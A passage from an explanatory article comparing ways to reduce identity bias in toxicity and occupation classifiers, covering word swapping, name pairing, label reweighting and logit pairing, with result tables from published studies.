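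The two groups now have equal scores, but mentioning either one still predicts toxicity, as it does with masking. Swapping can't fix this because it only changes which orientation a toxic comment mentions. Bringing both scores down to 0.16, the score of all other comments, would require more harmless comments that mention sexual orientation, or fewer toxic ones.

The zero gap is expected for a bag-of-words logistic regression. Suppose training has found the best weights. Exchanging the weights of "gay" and "straight" leaves the training error unchanged, because every text has a swapped counterpart with the same label. The error function of logistic regression is convex (bowl-shaped), so the average of the two sets of weights is at least as good as either, and it gives both words the same weight. This argument holds only if every swap is reversible, and the swap for "her" is not.

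Neural networks have no such guarantee, because their error functions aren't convex. Augmentation makes them more likely to score swapped texts alike but doesn't ensure it, and their scores may still differ between identity words in new contexts. Garg and colleagues therefore propose the more direct method of adding a penalty during training whenever a text and its swapped copy receive different scores.

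### One-sided augmentation and substitution

Training from scratch on swapped copies alone would reverse the bias, as the table shows. One-sided augmentation makes sense as a second phase of training, for a model already trained on ordinary text. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on BERT and a related model, ALBERT, using swapped sentences from Wikipedia. One-sided augmentation shifted the models' associations between gender and occupation more than the two-sided version did, but it sometimes created associations in the opposite direction.

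They therefore used the two-sided version for their main results, pretraining both models from scratch on original and swapped text. In one test, the models rated how similar a sentence about a man or a woman was to the same sentence about, say, a nurse. For the larger version of BERT, the correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each occupation fell from 0.56 to 0.06, although the 0.06 figure varied a lot between training runs. Performance on the ordinary sentence similarity task stayed at 0.89.

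Swapping identity words in the pretraining text didn't reduce the gender gap on the Bias in Bios biographies. Webster and colleagues measured how steeply an occupation's gap rises with its share of women, and the slope was 0.29 before augmentation and 0.32 after, a difference within the margin of error. They hadn't swapped words in the biographies, so the models could relearn the skew from that labelled data. A developer who wants to debias a classifier should probably augment the labelled data too.

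Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *FairLangProc*, augmented the labelled data in a small test of their software package for fairness methods. On GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, BERT averaged 77.5 with swapped copies and 77.4 without them. Few of these tasks have much to do with gender, so the result mostly shows that the extra copies don't hurt general performance.

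Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues introduced substitution in *It's All in the Name* (2019). For each document, a virtual coin toss decides whether their program swaps all of the gendered words or none, so that the document stays coherent. They avoided duplicates because training takes longer on twice as much text, and because duplicated text has unusual statistics, with almost every word occurring an even number of times. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) describes substitution as an established variant, alongside the one-sided and two-sided versions.

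Substitution equalises the groups only on average. In a corpus as small as the toy one, chance would typically leave the toxic shares for "gay" and "straight" about five percentage points apart. The difference shrinks as the corpus grows, so substitution suits large collections of text better than small labelled datasets.

### Swapping names

Hall Maudslay and colleagues also argue that leaving names alone can make bias worse. If a text introduces Tom and then says he is "a successful and powerful executive", Lu and colleagues' rule leaves "he" unchanged because it refers to Tom. The copy is then identical to the original, so the training data contain the link between "he" and "executive" twice. Lu and colleagues' own results lend this some support. In a language model, swapping every listed word reduced occupational bias by 85%, but swapping all except those that refer to named people reduced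 it by only 46%.

The solution is to swap the names too. Hall Maudslay and colleagues took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from US Social Security records and used a program to pair them. The two names in a pair should be similarly common and similarly specific to one gender. Matching on frequency alone might pair "John" with "Taylor", which many women and men share, so the swap would often fail to change the apparent gender. Matching on specificity alone might pair "James" with "Sybil", which is so rare that after the swap it would occur mostly in text originally about men and become a new signal of male contexts. A separate program identifies when words such as "Rose" and "Mark" are names.

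The methods were tested on word embeddings. One test measures how much more strongly male words are associated with maths, as opposed to art, than female words are. A score of zero means male and female words don't differ in this association.

| Treatment of the training text | News articles | Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| Augmentation, exempting words that refer to named people | 1.16 | 1.52 |
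| Augmentation with names swapped | −0.49 | 1.06 |
| Substitution with names swapped | −0.19 | 1.05 |

Name swapping helps, though a large gender association remains in embeddings trained on Wikipedia. It didn't harm a sentiment classifier that used the embeddings to judge film reviews. But even after name swapping and substitution, a program could still guess from the Wikipedia embeddings whether a previously biased word had leaned male or female, with 88.9% accuracy.

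### Finding more word pairs

CDA depends on its word list as much as removal does. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that a list of pairs also assumes two genders, and that some pairs may backfire. Pairing "manager" with "manageress", for example, treats "manager" as a male word.

Short lists can also leave much of the bias in place. *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues, 2022) starts with 10 pairs and uses word embeddings to find more. For each pair, its program takes the ten words most similar to each member, considers every combination, and keeps those whose two words share enough neighbours. From "man–woman" it finds "father–mother" and "boy–girl", but also "guy–wife".

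They trained a convolutional network, which looks for telling short phrases, on Wikipedia comments and on posts from Stormfront.

| | Wikipedia: counterfactual gap | Wikipedia: AUC | Stormfront: counterfactual gap | Stormfront: AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No augmentation | 0.0084 | 0.959 | 0.067 | 0.828 |
| Augmentation, 10 pairs | 0.0086 | 0.958 | 0.057 | 0.816 |
| Augmentation, longer list | 0.0045 | 0.957 | 0.031 | 0.806 |

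The longer list roughly halved the gap on both datasets, while the short one had little effect. With the longer list, AUC fell very slightly on Wikipedia and by about two percentage points on Stormfront. The comparison favors the longer list because Wadhwa and colleagues also used it to create the swapped test texts. They also added copies with some identity terms masked, so the improvement isn't due to swapping alone.

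Swapping may also affect words that aren't on the swap list. Webster and colleagues replaced only names beginning with A to M, choosing the gender of each new name at random. They then counted the words that BERT associated with one gender when it completed sentences about people with various names. The count fell from 3.9 to 1.2 per sentence template for names from A to M, and from 2.5 to 2.0 for names from N to Z. The second drop is small, but it suggests that swapping weakens associations with gender in general as well as with particular words.

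### Results on sexist tweets

Park and colleagues swapped male and female terms in the training tweets that had led their classifiers to treat "You are a good woman" as sexist. They then trained a convolutional network, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which reads the words in order, and a GRU with attention weights. They averaged the results over ten runs.

| Network | Swapped copies | AUC on tweets | AUC on templates | False negative difference | False positive difference |
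| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | No | 0.906 | 0.635 | 0.305 | 0.263 |
| Convolutional | Yes | 0.898 | 0.676 | 0.164 | 0.104 |
| GRU | No | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.301 | 0.254 |
| GRU | Yes | 0.879 | 0.657 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| GRU with attention | No | 0.890 | 0.631 | 0.315 | 0.306 |
| GRU with attention | Yes | 0.879 | 0.667 | 0.114 | 0.098 |

For the plain GRU, both equality differences fell by about 85%, while AUC on real tweets fell by less than one percentage point. The convolutional network lost the same amount of AUC, but more than half of its false negative equality difference remained. Park and colleagues suspect that networks that focus on a few words, such as convolutional and attention networks, learn biased cues more easily.

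The AUC on the templates was much less impressive, remaining below 0.68 for all three networks after swapping. An equality difference near zero means only that a classifier errs about equally often on sentences about men and women, so the GRU could become fair on this measure and still classify the templates poorly. Part of the reason is probably that the tweets are labeled for sexism, whereas a template sentence counts as abusive if it contains a word such as "disgusting" or "stupid".

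Other remedies in the same study support this reading. Training the GRU first on the larger set of abusive tweets raised its template AUC to 0.761 but left equality differences of 0.241 and 0.181. The more varied data improved its detection of abuse but, unlike swapping, did not make it treat the genders alike. Word embeddings that other researchers had edited to remove gender stereotypes did little by themselves, but combined with swapping they cut the GRU's differences to 0.006 and 0.027, with an AUC of 0.873 on the tweets.

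### Results on real posts about women and men

Templates are artificial, and a classifier could treat them fairly but still make more mistakes on real posts about women. In *Towards Fairer NLP Models*, Sobhani and Delany (2024) measured the gap on real posts. They used grammatical patterns such as "my mother" and "his name" to find posts about a man or a woman, then compared how often BERT recognised each class of post for the two genders.

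The experiments used three datasets: the tweets collected by Waseem and Hovy, about 24,000 tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), with posts from Twitter, Reddit and hate sites. Full augmentation copied every training post, while selective augmentation copied only those that the patterns identified as being about a man or a woman. A positive gap in the table means BERT recognised the class more often in posts about women.

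| Dataset and class | Gap: original | Gap: full | Gap: selective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waseem and Hovy, offensive | 0.093 | 0.072 | 0.039 |
| Waseem and Hovy, harmless | −0.086 | −0.050 | −0.060 |
| Davidson, offensive | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Davidson, harmless | −0.083 | −0.075 | −0.053 |
| SBIC, offensive | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| SBIC, harmless | −0.109 | −0.068 | −0.032 |

The original classifiers flagged posts about women too readily. On SBIC, the false positive rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for women than for men. Both kinds of augmentation reduced five of the six gaps, but the gap for the offensive class in the Davidson tweets rose slightly. That gap was already small because BERT recognised almost 98% of those tweets, and the rise is too small to mean much in an average over three random splits.

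| Dataset | Average class accuracy: original | Full | Selective | Training posts: original | Full | Selective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waseem and Hovy | 82.7% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 13,000 | 26,000 | 16,000 |
| Davidson | 93.0% | 92.8% | 92.7% | 20,000 | 38,000 | 24,000 |
| SBIC | 80.8% | 80.5% | 80.8% | 28,000 | 56,000 | 36,000 |

Selective augmentation did better than full augmentation on four of the six gaps, with far fewer copies and little or no loss of accuracy. Full augmentation also duplicates every post that doesn't mention gender, so the swapped posts make up a smaller share of the training data, which may be why it did worse. Its largest loss was on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, where the share of offensive tweets that BERT detected fell from 85.5% to 81.8%.

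These results are encouraging because swapping directly targets the counterfactual gap and doesn't automatically shrink the group gap. Chen and colleagues found that swapping did little to reduce the group gap on the Bias in Bios biographies.

### Choosing which copies to add

Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, went further and dropped some of the original texts as well as some of the copies. They argue that many copies are redundant and that some even reinforce stereotypes. To rank the copies, they train a classifier briefly and calculate

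GE(x) = ‖g(x) − g(c(x))‖

where g(x) is the list of raw outputs for text x, before the classifier converts them into probabilities. This "gender equity" score measures how far the outputs move when the gendered words and names change. Changing "Kate you stupid woman!" to "Kareem you stupid man!" gives a score of 0.11. A text without gendered words scores zero, because its copy is identical. Such texts are common: one of their datasets has 16,907 tweets but only about 1,600 gendered pronouns.

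Their best recipe keeps a random 30% to 50% of the original texts and adds the highest-scoring copies, up to half of them. The training set is then at most half the size of the fully augmented one. They tested the recipe with BERT and the related model RoBERTa on the sexist tweets, the Wikipedia comments and a sample of 125,000 comments from Civil Comments. One of their three fairness measures compares how often a classifier flags template sentences before and after a gender swap. The recipe beat both full augmentation and substitution on all three measures, for both models and all three datasets, and AUC fell by no more than 3%.

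The comparison slightly favors pruning. For each way of ranking the texts, Zayed and colleagues tried 18 combinations of originals and copies and reported the fairest one that kept the loss of AUC within 3%, while full augmentation had no such settings to adjust. The ranking itself still seems to matter, because adding the lowest-scoring copies first gave the worst fairness despite the same tuning. There was also little room for improvement, since the classifiers scored about 0.96 or higher even without augmentation on the measure that compares flagging rates, where 1 is perfect.

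Full augmentation slightly raised AUC on the sexist tweets in this study. Zayed and colleagues suggest that the copies helped because the task itself concerns gender. But AUC fell slightly for Park and colleagues' networks on a similar set of tweets, so the effect on accuracy probably depends on the model as well as the task.

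## The case for balancing labels across groups

Unlike word removal and CDA, label balancing assumes that the problem is the mix of examples, not their wording. In the toy corpus, "gay" predicts toxicity because few harmless comments contain it. If there were enough of them, a classifier would gain nothing from relying on the word.

Balancing with real examples uses only text that people wrote, so it avoids the broken sentences and nonsensical swaps that masking and CDA can produce. In the toy corpus, mentioning either orientation still predicts toxicity after masking or CDA, and balancing can fix this too.

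The main drawback of balancing is that the developer has to know which group each training text is about. A word list may be enough to identify the group in comments, but balancing biographies by gender, unlike scrubbing them, requires a record of each person's gender.

### Four ways to change the mix

Adding real examples is the most direct method. Of the toy comments with neither word, 16.25% are toxic. To bring "gay" down to the same rate, the developer needs about 269 extra harmless comments containing it, since 60/(100 + 269) ≈ 0.163. The weight on "gay" then falls from +2.05 to almost zero. "Straight" still scores 0.10, so a counterfactual gap of 0.06 remains until the developer also adds about seven toxic comments containing "straight".

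Undersampling reaches the same rate by dropping examples. It would keep all 40 harmless comments with "gay" but only 8 of the 60 toxic ones, leaving the classifier far fewer examples from which to learn what abuse containing the word looks like.

Oversampling repeats examples the developer already has. Each of the 40 harmless comments would have to appear almost eight times, and a neural network might memorise them instead of learning anything general about the word.

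Reweighting keeps every example once but changes how much its error counts during training. Kamiran and Calders describe it, along with resampling, in *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination* (2012). An example from group g with label y gets the weight

W(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

where P(g) is the share of examples from the group, P(y) is the share with the label, and P(g, y) is the share with both. The top of the fraction is the share one would expect if group and label were unrelated. Combinations that are rarer than expected therefore get weights above 1.

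| Comments containing | Label | Expected number | Actual number | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "gay" | Toxic | 20 | 60 | 0.33 |
| "gay" | Harmless | 80 | 40 | 2.00 |
| "straight" | Toxic | 20 | 10 | 2.00 |
| "straight" | Harmless | 80 | 90 | 0.89 |
| neither word | Toxic | 160 | 130 | 1.23 |
| neither word | Harmless | 640 | 670 | 0.96 |

After weighting, each of the three sets is 20% toxic, and a logistic regression gives every comment a score of 0.20. The counterfactual gap is zero, accuracy is 80% and AUC is 0.50, the same as with token deletion. The two methods would differ on real text, where a reweighted classifier can still use "gay" in combination with the words around it.

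Many comments contain several identity terms, and some combinations are too rare to count reliably. The weight can also be written as P(y)/P(y | g), where P(y | g) is the share of the group's examples with label y, and a model can estimate that share instead. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) estimates it from a comment's identity words and length, using random forests, which combine many decision trees.

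### Choosing what to balance

"Balanced" can mean several things when there are many classes. Han, Baldwin and Cohn compared three versions in *Balancing out Bias* (2021), using the Bias in Bios biographies. They left BERT unchanged and trained a small classifier on its representations.

| What the weights equalise | Accuracy | Root mean square gender gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 82.3% | 16.0 points |
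| Women and men overall | 82.3% | 15.6 points |
| Women and men within each occupation | 79.4% | 9.7 points |
| Every combination of gender and occupation | 74.7% | 7.4 points |

Equalising the overall numbers of women and men barely helped, because most of the nurses were still women and most of the surgeons were still men. To reduce the gap, balancing has to change the association between gender and occupation. The last version has the smallest gap, but it also gives a rare occupation such as rapper as much weight as a common one such as professor, which probably explains much of its large loss of accuracy.

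Balancing doesn't always reduce accuracy. Han and colleagues also classified the sentiment of tweets in African American English and Standard American English. Reweighting cut the gap between the two from 31.0 to 21.5 points and raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0%.

### Adding harmless text to the Wikipedia comments

Dixon and colleagues added examples from Wikipedia articles, because harmless comments containing words such as "gay" were too rare on the talk pages to collect cheaply. They assumed the article text was harmless, and human raters agreed for 99.5% of a sample of 1,000.

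For each identity term with a clear skew, they added enough article text to bring the toxic share of texts containing the term into line with that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because their convolutional network was sensitive to length and toxic comments tend to be short. They added 4,620 texts in total, which increased the size of the dataset by less than 4%. The published word frequencies suggest that, ignoring length, "gay" alone needed about 3,200 of them.

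They compared this classifier with the original and with a control that had 4,620 random pieces of article text added to its training data. They trained each version ten times. The last row of the table uses "pinned AUC", which measures how well a classifier ranks an equal mix of texts about one group and texts from the whole test set.

| Measure | Original | Random text added | Balanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
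| AUC on Wikipedia comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Equality difference, false positives | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Equality difference, false negatives | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| Equality difference, pinned AUC | 6.4 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

An equality difference over 51 terms can't exceed 51 for a single classifier, so these totals probably cover all ten training runs. The false positive difference fell by 29%, with almost no loss in AUC on real comments. The control got slightly worse, so the extra text alone didn't cause the improvement. The false negative difference also fell, though one might have expected the classifier to miss more abuse containing the added words.

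This is a good result for such a small change to the data, though more than two-thirds of the false positive difference remained. Because articles read very differently from comments, the network may have learned partly that encyclopedic prose is harmless, which would do less to prevent false positives on ordinary comments containing "gay". Its better results on the templates, which don't resemble articles, suggest that it also learned something about the words.

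### Balanced data made by swapping words

Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, concluded that balancing the training data was the most effective way to make toxicity classifiers fairer. But they balanced the data by swapping identity words so that each group appeared in the same sentences, which is a form of CDA. As in the toy corpus, swapping also gave each group the same proportion of toxic sentences.

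They also tested a version that balanced the labels without swapping identities. They generated extra toxic comments by replacing words in existing ones, until about half of the comments about each group were toxic. They trained three language models on each version. The table shows AUC and the average change in a model's score when "Black" and "white" identities are swapped.

| Model | AUC: original data | Swapped | Labels evened | Change in score: original data | Swapped | Labels evened |
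| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALBERT | 0.847 | 0.848 | 0.816 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.032 |
| BERT | 0.830 | 0.837 | 0.817 | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0.022 |
| RoBERTa | 0.851 | 0.873 | 0.842 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.036 |

Swapping did much better on both measures. Elsafoury and colleagues also compared the gaps between groups on three performance measures, for gender, race and religion. Swapping reduced all three gaps in seven of the nine combinations of model and attribute, while balancing the labels did so in only two.

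This isn't strong evidence against label balancing as Dixon and colleagues practised it. The data was balanced with artificial toxic comments instead of real harmless ones, which left it far more toxic than the original. Elsafoury and colleagues suspect this is why the models flagged more harmless comments. The test set also favored swapping, because its sentences came from the same swapping procedure. Even the gaps between groups were therefore measured on near-identical sentences, so they reveal little about how the models treat the different things people actually write about each group.

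### Why closing one gap can leave the other open

CDA and label balancing aim at different kinds of fairness. CDA targets the counterfactual gap, while balancing removes the association between label and group across real texts. Supporters of balancing usually judge it by the group gap.

The argument for the counterfactual gap is that it isolates the effect of the identity term, whereas error rates on real texts can differ for many reasons. Anthis and Veitch (2023) point out in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that American courts have often reasoned in a similar way. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a racial disparity in death sentences was not enough to prove discrimination. The argument for the group gap is that it measures errors on the texts people actually write, which are the errors that affect them.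 A recruiting system that overlooks a female surgeon harms her even if it would also have overlooked the same biography with "he" in it.

A classifier can have a counterfactual gap of zero and still have different false positive rates for different groups. Suppose 30 of 100 harmless comments about gay people contain the word "sex", as do 10 of 100 harmless comments about straight people. A classifier that flags every comment containing "sex" ignores the words "gay" and "straight", so its counterfactual gap is zero, but its false positive rates are 30% and 10%.

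Now suppose the classifier also flags comments that contain both "straight" and "marriage", including another 20 of the harmless comments about straight people. Both groups now have a false positive rate of 30%, so the gap has closed. But the classifier has only offset the first unfair pattern with a second, because it would not flag those 20 comments if "gay" replaced "straight".

Theorists disagree about how closely counterfactual fairness is related to demographic parity, which requires a classifier to give each label equally often to every group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) replies that this holds only under narrow causal assumptions. For any classifier that satisfies parity but ignores such assumptions,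 one can construct a causal model that fits the data and under which the classifier is counterfactually unfair.

Anthis and Veitch show when counterfactual fairness matches group fairness. If group and label are associated only because both affected which examples entered the dataset, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equal error rates across groups. If the association instead comes from biased labels, it is equivalent to demographic parity. Both results assume that the group has no real effect on the correct label and that no causal effects cancel out.

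These theories also define a counterfactual more strictly than as a word swap. It is the text that would have been written if the person had belonged to another group, so a woman's biography might differ in its topics and style as well as its pronouns. Swapping changes only the listed words, which makes a counterfactual gap of zero a weaker condition than full counterfactual fairness.

Even a fully counterfactually fair classifier can have a gap between groups. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) prove a general upper limit on that gap for a trait that is correlated with the protected attribute but not caused by it. The limit is the largest change in a prediction that the trait could produce when the task-relevant content is held fixed, averaged over that content. The gap is therefore zero if the classifier ignores the trait,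 and it can be larger the more the classifier relies on the trait.

### Both remedies tested on both gaps

Chen and colleagues tested CDA and label balancing on both kinds of measure. Most earlier studies of CDA had reported only counterfactual measures, although Garg and colleagues had noticed a tradeoff between the two kinds in toxicity classifiers.

The first task was to predict occupations from the Bias in Bios biographies. Chen and colleagues kept the first sentence of each biography but blanked out the occupation, which made the task easier than in the original study. They measured the counterfactual gap as the difference in true positive rate between female and male versions of the same biographies. The table gives BERT's root mean square for each gap over the 28 occupations, averaged over three runs.

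| Method | Accuracy | Group gap (points) | Counterfactual gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.6% | 7.5 | 1.46 |
| CDA | 95.7% | 6.5 | 0.14 |
| Oversampling | 95.7% | 6.2 | 0.81 |
| Undersampling | 95.0% | 5.3 | 0.60 |
| Reweighting | 95.5% | 4.6 | 0.38 |
| Oversampling and CDA | 95.7% | 5.5 | 0.12 |
| Undersampling and CDA | 95.1% | 4.7 | 0.13 |
| Reweighting and CDA | 95.8% | 4.6 | 0.15 |

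On this task, CDA removed about 90% of the counterfactual gap but only 13% of the group gap, a reduction no larger than the variation between runs. Balancing labels by reweighting reduced both gaps, removing 74% of the counterfactual gap and 38% of the group gap. It probably reduced both because weakening the link between gender and occupation makes pronouns and other gendered wording less useful for predicting occupation.

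Combining reweighting with CDA matched the better of the two methods on each measure, and accuracy didn't fall. Across BERT and ALBERT, undersampling lowered accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points, with or without CDA, while every other method stayed within 0.3 points of the original accuracy, so the drop seems to come from throwing away data.

Han and colleagues' reweighting shrank the group gap by a similar proportion, 39%, but lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. They used biographies without the first sentence and didn't train BERT itself on the task, so their classifier had less other evidence to use.

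The second task was to detect toxicity in comments from Civil Comments about women or men. The two measures differed even on which gender the original classifier favored. In the table, a positive number means BERT recognized the class more often in comments about women, or in the female version of a comment. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Toxic: group gap | Toxic: counterfactual gap | Harmless: group gap | Harmless: counterfactual gap |
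| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −2.77 | 2.33 | 1.28 | −0.73 |
| CDA | −2.62 | 0.36 | 1.52 | −0.24 |
| Oversampling | 2.21 | 5.24 | 0.20 | −0.88 |
| Undersampling | 1.61 | 4.56 | 0.37 | −1.34 |
| Reweighting | 2.09 | 4.92 | 0.39 | −1.05 |
| Oversampling and CDA | −1.11 | 0.39 | 0.79 | −0.15 |
| Undersampling and CDA | −1.66 | 0.14 | 0.57 | −0.11 |
| Reweighting and CDA | 0.56 | 1.08 | 0.62 | −0.24 |

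The original classifier gave more false alarms on real comments about men than about women, but changing a comment's wording from male to female made a false alarm more likely. CDA shrank the counterfactual gaps for both toxic and harmless comments but slightly widened the group gap for harmless ones. Balancing reduced the group gaps but roughly doubled the counterfactual gap for toxic comments.

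This resembles the "marriage" example. In the training data, 12.1% of comments about men and 10.0% of comments about women were toxic. Reweighting therefore gives toxic comments about women a weight of 1.08 and those about men 0.90. This raises the scores of female words, which were already slightly too high in the swap test. Reweighting probably narrows the group gap by making the classifier rely more on gender words.

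All three combinations reduced all four gaps compared with the original classifier. AUC was between 0.924 and 0.932 for every method, and 0.925 for the original classifier. The group gaps for toxic comments are uncertain, with standard deviations of up to two points between runs.

Many comments mention both women and men, so swapping can change which gender a comment is mainly about. Combining the methods in the same way as for the biographies left most of the difference in flagging rates between the genders. Chen and colleagues tried several alternatives and reported the ones that worked best, so the results for the combined methods look a little better than a developer should expect on new data.

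Equal flagging rates are a poor target because comments about men are toxic more often. A perfect classifier would flag them about two percentage points more often, so a classifier with equal rates must make mistakes. The original BERT classifier's difference was 2.8 points, and reweighting cut it to 1.4, which is below the correct value.

### Swapping words before fine-tuning

Webster and colleagues had already found that using CDA in pretraining, then fine-tuning the model (training it further) on ordinary labelled data, left the gender gap on the biographies unchanged. Removing the bias in pretraining would be convenient, because one debiased model could serve many tasks.

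Chen and colleagues tested the version of ALBERT that Webster's team had pretrained with swapped text. After ordinary fine-tuning on the biographies, it had a group gap of 8.4 points and a counterfactual gap of 2.8, slightly worse than standard ALBERT's 7.9 and 2.6. Adding swapped copies to the fine-tuning data cut the counterfactual gap to 0.2 for both models.

In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) ran a similar comparison with larger models. They used 14 occupations from Bias in Bios (seven with mostly women and seven with mostly men) and comments about one gender from Civil Comments. The table shows their results for BERT in percentage points. The group gap is the difference in true positive rates, and the counterfactual gap is the average change in predicted probability.

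| Where they swapped words | Biographies: group gap | Biographies: counterfactual gap | Comments: group gap | Comments: counterfactual gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 13.5 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| Pretraining only | 13.2 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Both | 11.6 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

Swapping only during pretraining made almost no difference. Swapping during both pretraining and fine-tuning produced the smallest group gap on the biographies, but the margins of error are two to three points, so its advantage over swapping only during fine-tuning may be due to chance. Accuracy on the biographies barely changed. Swapping during fine-tuning reduced accuracy by 0.4 points on comments about women and 1.4 points on comments about men.

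In Tokpo and colleagues' study, swapping words during fine-tuning removed 84% of the counterfactual gap on the biographies but only about 10% of the group gap, much as in Chen's experiment. The results are similar even though Tokpo and colleagues found that the two gaps tended to rise and fall together there, which seems to conflict with Chen's findings. The studies differ more on the comments, where Tokpo and colleagues reduced the group gap by 39%. They swapped names as well as gender words, and kept only comments that were clearly about one gender and clearly toxic or harmless. Those choices leave fewer of the mixed comments that caused problems in Chen's experiment.

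Pretraining with swapped text may fail because it hides the association between gender and other words without removing it. Tokpo and colleagues trained a program to tell female words from male ones using BERT's internal representations, then applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". It matched 78% of them to the stereotypical gender in standard BERT and 75% in the version pretrained with swapped text. Fine-tuning on skewed labels can then lead the model to use the remaining association again.

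## Deletion and augmentation compared on the same data

The studies so far used different datasets, models and word lists, so they don't show which method improves fairness more for a given loss of performance. Few researchers have tested word removal and CDA on the same data. In the comparisons that exist, masking reduces the counterfactual gap much more than CDA does, and it lowers AUC about as little. The results for group gaps are mixed, because masking can narrow one such gap and widen another. Logit pairing, which penalises a classifier for scoring swapped copies differently, often gives a better trade-off between fairness and performance than either method.

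### Thirty-five identity terms in Wikipedia comments

The most detailed comparison is by Garg and colleagues. They trained convolutional networks on the 160,000 Wikipedia comments and measured AUC on the accompanying public test set. To measure fairness, they used a private collection of comments from another forum, where people mention identities more often. They started from 50 identity terms that Dixon and colleagues had used. They randomly picked 35 single words for masking and swapping and held out another 12 to test whether the benefits extend to words that were not masked or swapped. They used the remaining three terms, which are two-word phrases, only in the evaluation.

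The researchers trained each version ten times and averaged the results. They measured the counterfactual gap only on comments of at most ten words, because a swap is more likely to make sense in a short text. They also separated harmless comments from toxic ones, because a swap in a toxic comment more often creates an asymmetric pair, such as "that's so gay" and "that's so straight", which should not receive equal scores. They also tested each version on generated sentences whose context alone determines whether they are toxic.

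The table gives the counterfactual gap for each method. In the rows for logit pairing, λ is the strength of the penalty.

| Method | Harmless comments | Generated harmless sentences | Generated toxic sentences | Harmless comments, held-out terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.061 | 0.091 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.226 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
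| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.076 |

AUC was between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. On these figures alone, masking is far better than augmentation because it removes the whole gap on harmless comments, while augmentation removes 9% of it and widens the gap on generated harmless sentences.

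This is a much weaker result for augmentation than in the gender studies, where swapping words in the labelled data removed 80% to 90% of the counterfactual gap. The number of identities is a likely reason. Suppose each of 35 identity terms occurs in 100 comments, and 60% of the comments with "gay" are toxic, compared with 10% for each other term. A developer adds one copy of every comment, replacing its identity term with another chosen at random. "Gay" then occurs in its 100 original comments and about 100 copies of other comments, and 35% of these 200 are toxic. For each of the other terms, the toxic share is about 11%. Augmentation has reduced the difference from 50 percentage points to 24.

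Closing it completely would take all 34 possible copies of each comment that mentions an identity, making that set of comments 35 times as large. With two genders, one copy is enough. Garg and colleagues drew one random copy at a time for logit pairing. If they did something similar for augmentation, they trained their network on a dataset that was only partly balanced.

### What the constant AUC hides

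Garg and colleagues also measured true positive and true negative rates at a threshold of 0.5, using only comments that contain one of the 35 terms. The methods that reduced the counterfactual gap flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more toxic ones. AUC barely changes in such cases because it doesn't depend on the threshold and is calculated over all the test comments, including the many that mention no identity.

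The next table gives the group gaps. Garg and colleagues took the absolute difference between the rates for the two identity terms in each pair, then averaged over the pairs.

| Method | Gap in true negative rate | Gap in true positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Masking | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
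| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Masking more than halved the gap in true negative rates, so harmless comments about different groups received more equal treatment. But it increased the gap in true positive rates by 39%. Abuse of some groups probably depends more on the identity word itself, so hiding the word would make the classifier miss more of that abuse. Augmentation reduced the gap in true negative rates by 23% and left the gap in true positive rates unchanged. Masking would be better for site operators who mainly want to avoid silencing people unfairly, while those who also worry about leaving certain groups exposed to abuse have some reason to prefer augmentation.

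The scores for individual sentences show another weakness of masking. Each of the five sentences in the table is "Some people are" followed by the word at the head of the column. Of these words, only "Christian" was among the held-out terms.

| Method | "gay" | "straight" | "Jewish" | "Muslim" | "Christian" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Masking | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
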